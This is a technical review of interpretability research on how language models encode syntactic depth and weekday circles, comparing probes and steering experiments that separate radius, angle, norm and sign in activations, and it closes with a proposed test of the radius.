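Researchers have trained a projection so that the length of a word's projected vector reflects the word's depth in the sentence's structure. In dependency grammar, every word except the root depends on another word, its head. The root is usually the main verb, and a word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", "chase" has depth 0, "cats" and "mice" have depth 1, both articles and "cities" have depth 2, and "in" has depth 3.

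Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe is a matrix B that projects activations so that their lengths match the sentence's parse tree. One version is trained to make the squared norm of a word's projected activation, ‖B·h‖², equal to the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root. The projection's length, measured from zero, should then be 0 for the root, 1 for a word one link away, and √3 for a word three links away.

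The other version uses pairs of words. If d(i, j) is the number of links on the path between words i and j, training minimises the average of

| d(i, j) − ‖B·(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |.

This version has no fixed centre, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between them unchanged. But if we take the root of each sentence as the centre, a word's squared distance from it should equal the word's depth. Each sentence then has its own centre, much as each context does in matched subtraction.

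The squares come from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose each link in the tree has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and a word's position is the sum of the vectors for the links between it and the root. A word three links down then has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The path from "cats" to "mice" runs through "chase" and has two links, so the squared distance between them is 2. Given enough dimensions, squared lengths and distances can therefore match any tree exactly.

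### Adding an angle for the type of link

Distances alone do not show whether "cats" is the subject or the object of "chase". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Polar Probe, which also uses direction to distinguish the two. The probe's radius is the projected distance between two linked words, not the norm of either word, and its angle is the direction from one word to the other.

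Training combines two objectives. The first is the pairwise distance error of the structural probe. The second takes two links, with projected differences s and s′, and penalises

(cos(s, s′) − t)²,

where t is 1 if both links have the same type and 0 otherwise. All subject links should then point in the same direction, at right angles to all object links. The second objective has ten times the weight of the first.

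Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 sentences of English web text with hand-annotated trees. To measure how well direction reflects type, they used a score of 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation:

| Activations compared | Score for type of link |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| No probe | 80% |
| Polar Probe on an untrained model | 50% |

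The raw activations already do better than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that verbs, nouns and other word classes form separate groups, which makes the difference between a verb and its subject partly predictable. The Polar Probe found the links themselves about as well as the structural probe. It identified both the head and the type correctly for 70% of links in BERT-large, 63% in Llama 2 7B and 61% in Mistral 7B, each at layer 16.

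The polar probe worked best with about 128 dimensions, so "angle" here means a direction in a large space rather than an angle in a plane. A space that large has room for many types at right angles to each other.

Its two objectives can also conflict. In "the cover of the book of the teacher", one noun modifier depends on another. If both links have length 1 and the same direction, the squared distance from "cover" to "teacher" is 2² = 4, but it should be 2 because the path has two links. In "big old house", both adjectives depend on "house" through the same type of link. If these links had the same length and direction, "big" and "old" would be at the same point, but their squared distance should be 2. The trained probe therefore balances the two objectives, and its radius can't measure tree distance exactly wherever a link type repeats.

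### The 2025 re-evaluation

Average scores can hide such problems. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the pairwise structural probe and the Polar Probe on annotated web text and 80,000 generated sentences. For each sentence, it joined the words into the tree with the smallest total projected distance and checked which of the true links that tree contained.

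Both probes were biased towards words that stand close together. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", extra adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A separation of three words reduced accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Competing nouns also interfered with the probes, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", where "cat" stands next to the verb but is not its subject.

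Accuracy also fell with the depth of a link's head in the tree. At depth 10, the probes did about as well as the raw activations. The conflict over repeated types can't be the main reason, because the structural probe, which has no objective for types, had the same difficulty. A word's predictability made little difference, which counts against the idea that the probes simply follow word statistics. Over the whole test set, both probes were still far more accurate than raw distances.

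These tests did not include the version trained on depth, but they are relevant to its central idea, because a projection in which distances fail for deep links is unlikely to give reliable distances from the root. The scoring method also doesn't measure whether lengths are exact. The smallest tree depends only on which distances are shorter than others, so a probe can find every link even if its squared distances are far from whole numbers.

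### Finding a radial code or building one

The untrained-model control shows that a projection can't create syntactic information that isn't in the activations. The activations need not encode that information as a length, however, because the probe is trained to find the projection in which length fits it best.

A simple case shows how far this freedom goes. Suppose a model stores depth x along a single straight direction, and every activation also has a constant component in another direction. Nothing about this arrangement is radial. A probe with one output can still add the two components with suitable weights and produce

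‖B·h‖² = (0.6 + 0.33x)².

For depths 0 to 6, this gives 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.7. The average error is 0.34, and the values are in the correct order. A researcher would find that squared norm encodes depth, on both the training data and new sentences, even though the model stores depth as a position on a line. Real activations do often share a large constant component.

Testing on new sentences therefore protects against overfitting but not against this kind of construction. A stronger test would compare the squared norm with an ordinary linear probe for depth that uses the same number of dimensions. If the linear probe did equally well, the evidence for a radial code would be weak. Another test would look for the radial pattern in components found without depth labels.

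Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring without supplying the order of the days, which gives it an advantage here. Their circular probe is more like the depth probe, because its targets already form a circle. If seven class averages point in seven independent directions, a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane, including a circle with the days in alphabetical order. Keeping only five principal components reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Seven days have 360 circular orders, so a researcher can fit a probe to each and check whether the calendar order has the smallest error on new prompts. Even if it clearly does, the result would be evidence only about the angles, because all 360 probes have targets with a radius of 1.

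## Experiments that change radius or angle

To learn whether a model uses the radius, researchers have to change it while the model runs.

### Steering over a grid

Engels and colleagues varied both radius and angle in Mistral 7B, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At layer 5, they moved the weekday token's activation to 2,100 positions in the circular probe's plane, combining 21 radii from 0 to 2 with 100 angles. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts so that it could not reveal the original day. For each position, they recorded which day received the highest logit.

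The top answer depended mainly on the angle, so the plane divided roughly into sectors. Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

However, the top answer alone doesn't show changes in confidence. Suppose the logit of each answer is 4r times the cosine of the angle between the chosen position and the day that would make that answer correct. Along Monday's spoke, the same answer is then on top at every radius above 0, but its probability among the seven days rises from 20% at a radius of 0.1 to 69% at 1 and 91% at 2. The map of top answers would look the same if the probability stayed at 69% along the whole spoke. The grid therefore counts against the idea that the radius helps determine which day the model reads, but it can't show whether the radius encodes confidence or nothing.

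The choice of plane also matters, because fitting a circular probe suppresses natural variation in radius. Engels and colleagues steered both in the ordinary probe's plane and in the plane of the weekday cluster they had found with a sparse autoencoder. They replaced one day with another at layer 8 and measured how far the new day's answer led the original one. The average lead was 2.01 logits in the cluster's plane and 2.58 in the probe's plane. When they used the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the cluster's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's plane gave none. A test of radius could therefore use the cluster's plane with its original distances.

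### A map of sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues steered over a polar grid too, but measured sensitivity instead of the top answer. Let m be the centre of the ring, g(u) the vector from the centre to position u on the ring, and c the average activation for the day in the prompt. They replaced the activation h with

h + m + r·g(u) − c.

This intervention moves the day to a normalised radius r at position u and keeps whatever is specific to the sentence. The experiment used 70 of the simple weekday sentences, with 56 positions and 17 radii from 0 to 1.6. The ring was built in the full activation space, where seven averages can span up to six dimensions, so the spokes do not lie exactly in one plane.

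At each grid point, they measured how much a tiny change to the weekday token's activation at layer 2 alters the activation at the final full stop, 87.5% of the way through the model. The Jacobian J is the matrix of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. A small step in direction v changes the output by an amount proportional to ‖J·v‖. To combine all directions, they took the square root of the sum of J's squared entries.

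In Llama 3.1 8B, this overall sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The minima extended beyond the ring as spokes of low sensitivity, with higher sensitivity between them. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
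| Along the radius | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to all seven weekday averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The ratio of 1.14 for radius means that a small radial step has nearly the same effect between two days as at a day. It does not show that Llama is less sensitive to radius than to angle, since that comparison would require the effects of both steps at the same point. A random direction gives almost the same ratio, so Llama seems to respond slightly more to nearly any change when the activation lies between two days.

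When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer. In Llama and Mistral, the angle therefore seems to work more like a choice among seven days than a continuous quantity. The effect is much weaker in GPT-2 XL, and it does not appear in the other directions.

If the later layers use only the angle, radial steps on the grid should have almost no effect away from the centre, and the effect of steps along the ring should shrink in inverse proportion to the radius. A step of 0.1 ring radii changes the angle by 11 degrees at a radius of 0.5 but by only 4 degrees at 1.6. The published ratios cannot be used to test either prediction because they compare days with gaps at a single radius.

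### Weekday names and the meaning of low sensitivity

The seven minima could come from the seven weekday names in the vocabulary. These names have little probability at the full stop, but steering changed their logits considerably. Gupta and colleagues therefore set the logits of 14 weekday tokens, each name with and without a leading space, to minus infinity before computing the probabilities. The output then changed less overall, but its rate of change still had seven peaks around the ring.

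The logit of each weekday name changed fastest once per circuit, near its own day. The tokens with the clearest pattern of seven peaks were not weekday words, and their unembedding vectors were no closer to the weekday vectors than random tokens' vectors were. The weekday names therefore strengthen the pattern but do not fully explain it.

Earlier experiments had found that natural activations often lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues use low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally encounters that kind of activation, but they caution that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. Their own map gives a reason to doubt that it does, because the low-sensitivity spokes continue past the ring, even though a weekday at 1.6 times its usual distance is presumably rare in such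 simple sentences. The sensitive arcs could also depend on the fitted curve, because a different curve through the same seven averages would pass through other activations.

### Why the layer matters

Wurgaft and colleagues steered activations around the weekday ring in the same Llama model. They used calendar questions as prompts and changed the activation at layer 28, at the position where the model gives its answer. They grouped the activations by correct answer, drew a closed curve through the group averages, and moved between every pair of days in 50 steps. As the activation moved along the ring, probability shifted from each day to the next gradually instead of abruptly.

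To judge whether these outputs were natural, they drew a second curve through the model's average output distributions without steering. They then measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it, using the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ),

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. For weekdays, the average was 0.34 along the ring and 0.93 along straight lines between days. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

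Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the ring with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

Moving along a straight line changes both radius and angle, so it does not isolate the effect of radius. On an evenly spaced ring, the line from Monday to Thursday drops to 0.22 of the ring's radius. It stays in Monday's sector for the first 36% of its length, then crosses Tuesday's and Wednesday's sectors in the next 29%, whereas those two sectors make up two thirds of the path along the ring. Probability would therefore appear to jump from Monday to Thursday even if the model's output depended only on the angle. Angle alone is less able to explain why unrelated tokens sometimes become more probable than every weekday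 near the midpoint. This could be an effect of the small radius or of leaving the region where real activations lie. Either could also explain the wider spread that Sarfati and colleagues saw when they cut across a bend in a curve for numbers.

Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the calendar questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 again gave a stepped response, with sensitivity to movement along the ring 3.56 times as high between days as at days. Steering the answer position at layer 28 gave a smooth response. The difference between the two studies therefore does not come from the prompts.

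The intervention at layer 2 changes the day named in the question, stored at the weekday token, before nearly all of the model's layers have processed it. The intervention at layer 28 changes the day that the model is about to name, stored at the answer position. Replacing the day at the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. At the answer position, the same intervention failed until layer 18 and reached 83% at layer 31.

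Whether the output responds smoothly or in steps can depend on how many layers remain after the change. Suppose each layer removes 5% of a small deviation from the nearest day's spoke. After 26 layers, 26% of the deviation remains, but after four layers 81% does. A small change near a day then affects the output much less if it is made early than if it is made late. A smooth response to changes at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between Tuesday and Wednesday.

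### A circle that does not do the arithmetic

A model can also read a day from a circle and then calculate in another way. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama 3.1 8B turns the day or month into a number, adds, and converts the sum back. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then gets February. It does not find the day three days after Friday by turning Friday's angle, as one might expect from the small networks described in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which add by combining points on circles.

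The study first located the calculation by searching for small subspaces that each carry one input, so that copying that part of an activation into another prompt changes only that input. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, separate eight-dimensional subspaces at the last token carried the starting day and the number of days. Copying either had the intended effect in more than 98% of tests. Just after that block, a third subspace carried the answer equally well. Circular probes found the starting day at its own token in every layer, but did not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Llama had therefore combined the day and the number before that circle appeared.

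Copying between tasks gave more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, Llama answered an ordinary addition prompt with the sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, including some in which it added 100 and gave 114. Llama also makes more mistakes on questions that run past the end of the year, whereas a rotation would treat four months after November just like four months after January.

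Only 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The evidence is less clear for weekdays than for months, because the copied sums fit best if Monday counts as 5, for no obvious reason.

This is compatible with the steering results of Engels and colleagues. Changing the angle at the weekday token changes which day Llama later converts into a number, so the circle affects the answer even though Llama doesn't do the arithmetic on the circle.

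The sums have their own circles, with periods including 2, 5 and 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* multiplied the radius by ten when steering to a new angle on these circles. The paper suggests that needing such a large factor is a sign that these features alone may not override later computation.

However, the factor of ten is hard to interpret as a radius. If w is the probe's weight vector for one coordinate, the published formula multiplies the planned change by w/‖w‖ and adds the result to the activation. A planned change of x therefore changes the probe's reading by ‖w‖·x. If ‖w‖ were 0.1, multiplying the target radius by ten would produce a reading equal to the target at its ordinary radius plus 90% of the old reading. A large factor could then reflect the probe's units as well as resistance from later layers.

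### Changing the norm of the whole activation

Several other experiments compare direction with length, but the length they change is the norm of the whole activation, not the radius in a plane.

Vardhan and Teja wanted to know whether direction or norm matters more in Pythia models. A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, so they moved each activation the same distance δ in two ways. To change only the norm, they multiplied the activation by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖. To change only the direction, they turned it towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

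θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

With δ = 5, an activation with a norm of 20 either changes to a norm of 15 or 25, or turns by 14 degrees. They applied the changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M and measured how much its loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences rose from 4.107, the loss without any change.

| Distance moved | Rise in loss, norm changed | Rise in loss, direction changed | Ratio |
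|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Changing direction did more damage than changing norm at every distance. Normalization partly explains this, because it reduces the effect of changes in norm. The ratio of the two kinds of damage falls at large distances because predictions that are already very poor can't get much worse.

Verb agreement gave the opposite result. Vardhan and Teja tested whether the model preferred sentences such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs", which it did 89.5% of the time without intervention. At a distance of 5, changing the norm lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while changing the direction lowered it by 1.6. The small effect of direction is surprising because the same changes had raised the loss by 3.757, which makes the correct token about 43 times less likely on a geometric average.

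They suggest that the norm encodes a word's depth in the syntax tree, because the two correlate and scaling the norm removes most of the correlation. But the original correlation was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. A causal test fits their account somewhat better. Restoring the original layer normalization outputs undid 29.9% of the loss caused by norm changes and 13.7% of the loss caused by direction changes. Restoring the original attention outputs undid 15.2% and 28.4%, respectively, so most of the loss remained in every case.

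The pattern depends on the model. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses standard layer normalization, direction again affected the loss far more than the norm did. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, at small distances changing the norm did about five times as much damage as changing the direction. One RMSNorm model is not enough to show that the type of normalization causes the reversal. But the Llama and Mistral models in the weekday experiments also use RMSNorm, so it would be risky to assume that they behave like Pythia.

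Moving an activation along a spoke also mostly changes its direction by this measure. Suppose the centre is at (4, 0) in the plane and an activation with a norm of 10 projects to (4, 1). Doubling the radius moves the projection to (4, 2). This raises the activation's norm by only 1.5%, to 10.15, but turns its direction by 5.6 degrees. The radius in the plane could therefore matter even if the norm of the whole activation had no effect.

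The random turns do not test the radius either. Each Pythia-410M activation has 1,024 numbers, so the component of a random change in any given plane is typically only 4% as long as the whole change. Nearly all of the damage must have come from directions outside the plane.

### The norm under strong steering

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated norm from direction in ordinary steering, which adds a concept vector to the activation. They studied truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of sentiment-labelled texts in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

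A linear probe trained on the full activation and one trained on the activation rescaled to length one were almost equally accurate, while a probe trained on the norm alone was close to chance. For these concepts, the norm of the full activation therefore helps very little in predicting which side of the concept a text falls on.

The norm still affected steering. Let s be a vector of length one in the concept's direction and v a vector of length one along the part of the activation at right angles to it. Aparin and Gaintseva replaced the activation with

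β·‖h‖·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v),

where γ is the cosine of the angle to the concept's direction and β rescales the norm. They could thus change the norm while keeping the direction fixed. At γ = 0.7, their strongest setting, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower values mean better predictions.) Measures of the concept in the output stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the values of β they tested.

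A fixed norm can cause trouble, probably because turning an activation toward a concept shrinks everything else it contains. If the activation starts at right angles to the concept, turning it to γ = 0.7 shrinks this other content to 71% of its original length. Adding enough of the concept vector to reach the same γ leaves the other content unchanged but makes the whole activation 40% longer. Turning the activation with β set to 1.2 raises the other content to 86% of its original length.

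Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that a larger norm leaves more room for information about the context. This can't be the complete explanation, because all seven models use RMSNorm, which removes the extra length before the next block reads the activation. The extra length can matter only by making later blocks' outputs smaller relative to the steered activation. They steered at only one depth, three quarters of the way through each model, so their experiments don't show whether the benefit would be the same at other depths.

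### Signs and magnitudes

A third way to divide an activation is to separate the sign of each number from its size. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue that the signs carry the content and the magnitudes carry confidence. In their main test, they replaced every positive number in the final activation with 1 and every negative number with −1, then applied the unembedding matrix as usual. Across four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this preserved 56 to 94% of top-five accuracy, which is how often the model's top five tokens included the right one. When they shuffled the signs among the coordinates, accuracy fell to zero.

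The signs alone preserve much of an activation's direction. If the activation's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the vector of signs has a cosine of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original, while shuffled signs have a cosine near 0. The test therefore compares a roughly correct direction with a random one, and one would expect a large difference if direction carries most of the content.

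The evidence that magnitude reflects confidence is weaker. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the 800 coordinates with the largest magnitudes predicted tokens at least as well as all the coordinates did. This suggests that magnitude indicates which coordinates are useful, but it does not show that magnitudes rise when the model is more certain, and accuracy over the top five tokens can't measure certainty.

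They also changed signs while the models were running. Reversing the signs typical of a concept lowered the logits of its words by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model, but only once they had reversed a few hundred coordinates. Reversing random coordinates did not have this effect. In another test, they corrupted the subject of a factual prompt and then restored only the original signs at one early layer. This recovered a median of 94 to 100% of the correct answer's lost probability in eight models. The signs clearly affect the output, but reversing a sign moves a coordinate by twice its magnitude, so comparing signs with magnitudes would require changes of equal size, like those of Vardhan and Teja.

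The signs and magnitudes of the coordinates do not correspond to the angle and radius in a plane. A weekday ring usually spreads over thousands of coordinates that also hold other content. Suppose one coordinate is 0.5 from other content and −0.3 from the weekday, for a total of 0.2. Doubling the radius changes the weekday's part to −0.6 and the total to −0.1, which flips the coordinate's sign without changing the angle in the weekday plane.

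### Isolating the radius in the plane

None of these experiments reports how a model's probabilities for the seven days change with the radius at a fixed angle. A direct test could use the calendar questions:

1. Run each question with all seven starting days and use the average of the seven activations as the centre, as in matched subtraction.
2. Choose a layer at which the weekday token still affects the answer. In Llama, this means a layer no later than about 14.
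3. Let e be the vector of length one that points outwards along the day's spoke. Replace h with h + (r′ − r)·e, where r is the original radius and r′ the new one. The angle and everything outside the plane stay the same.
4. Repeat with steps of equal length along the ring and in random directions outside the plane. Gupta and colleagues used equal-length controls of this type in their time-of-day test.
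5. Repeat the radial steps with the norm of the whole activation held constant, by rescaling the part outside the plane. In the earlier example of a doubled radius, this part would have to shrink by only 1.8%.
6. Record the probability of every weekday and the total for all other tokens.

If the radius encodes confidence, shortening it should move probability from the correct day to other days, while the total probability on weekdays stays high. If it encodes the presence of a weekday, shortening it should bring the output closer to what the model produces when the question names no day, as in "What day is two days after that?" If the model does not use the radius, radial steps should have no more effect than random steps of the same length.

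Very small and very large radii may disrupt the model simply because they rarely occur. The test should therefore also swap radii between real prompts, for instance by giving the activation from a definite question the radius from a prompt that expresses doubt about the same day. Doubt shortened the radius only slightly in the prompts with two candidate days, so the experiment would need many prompts and a random step of the same size for comparison.
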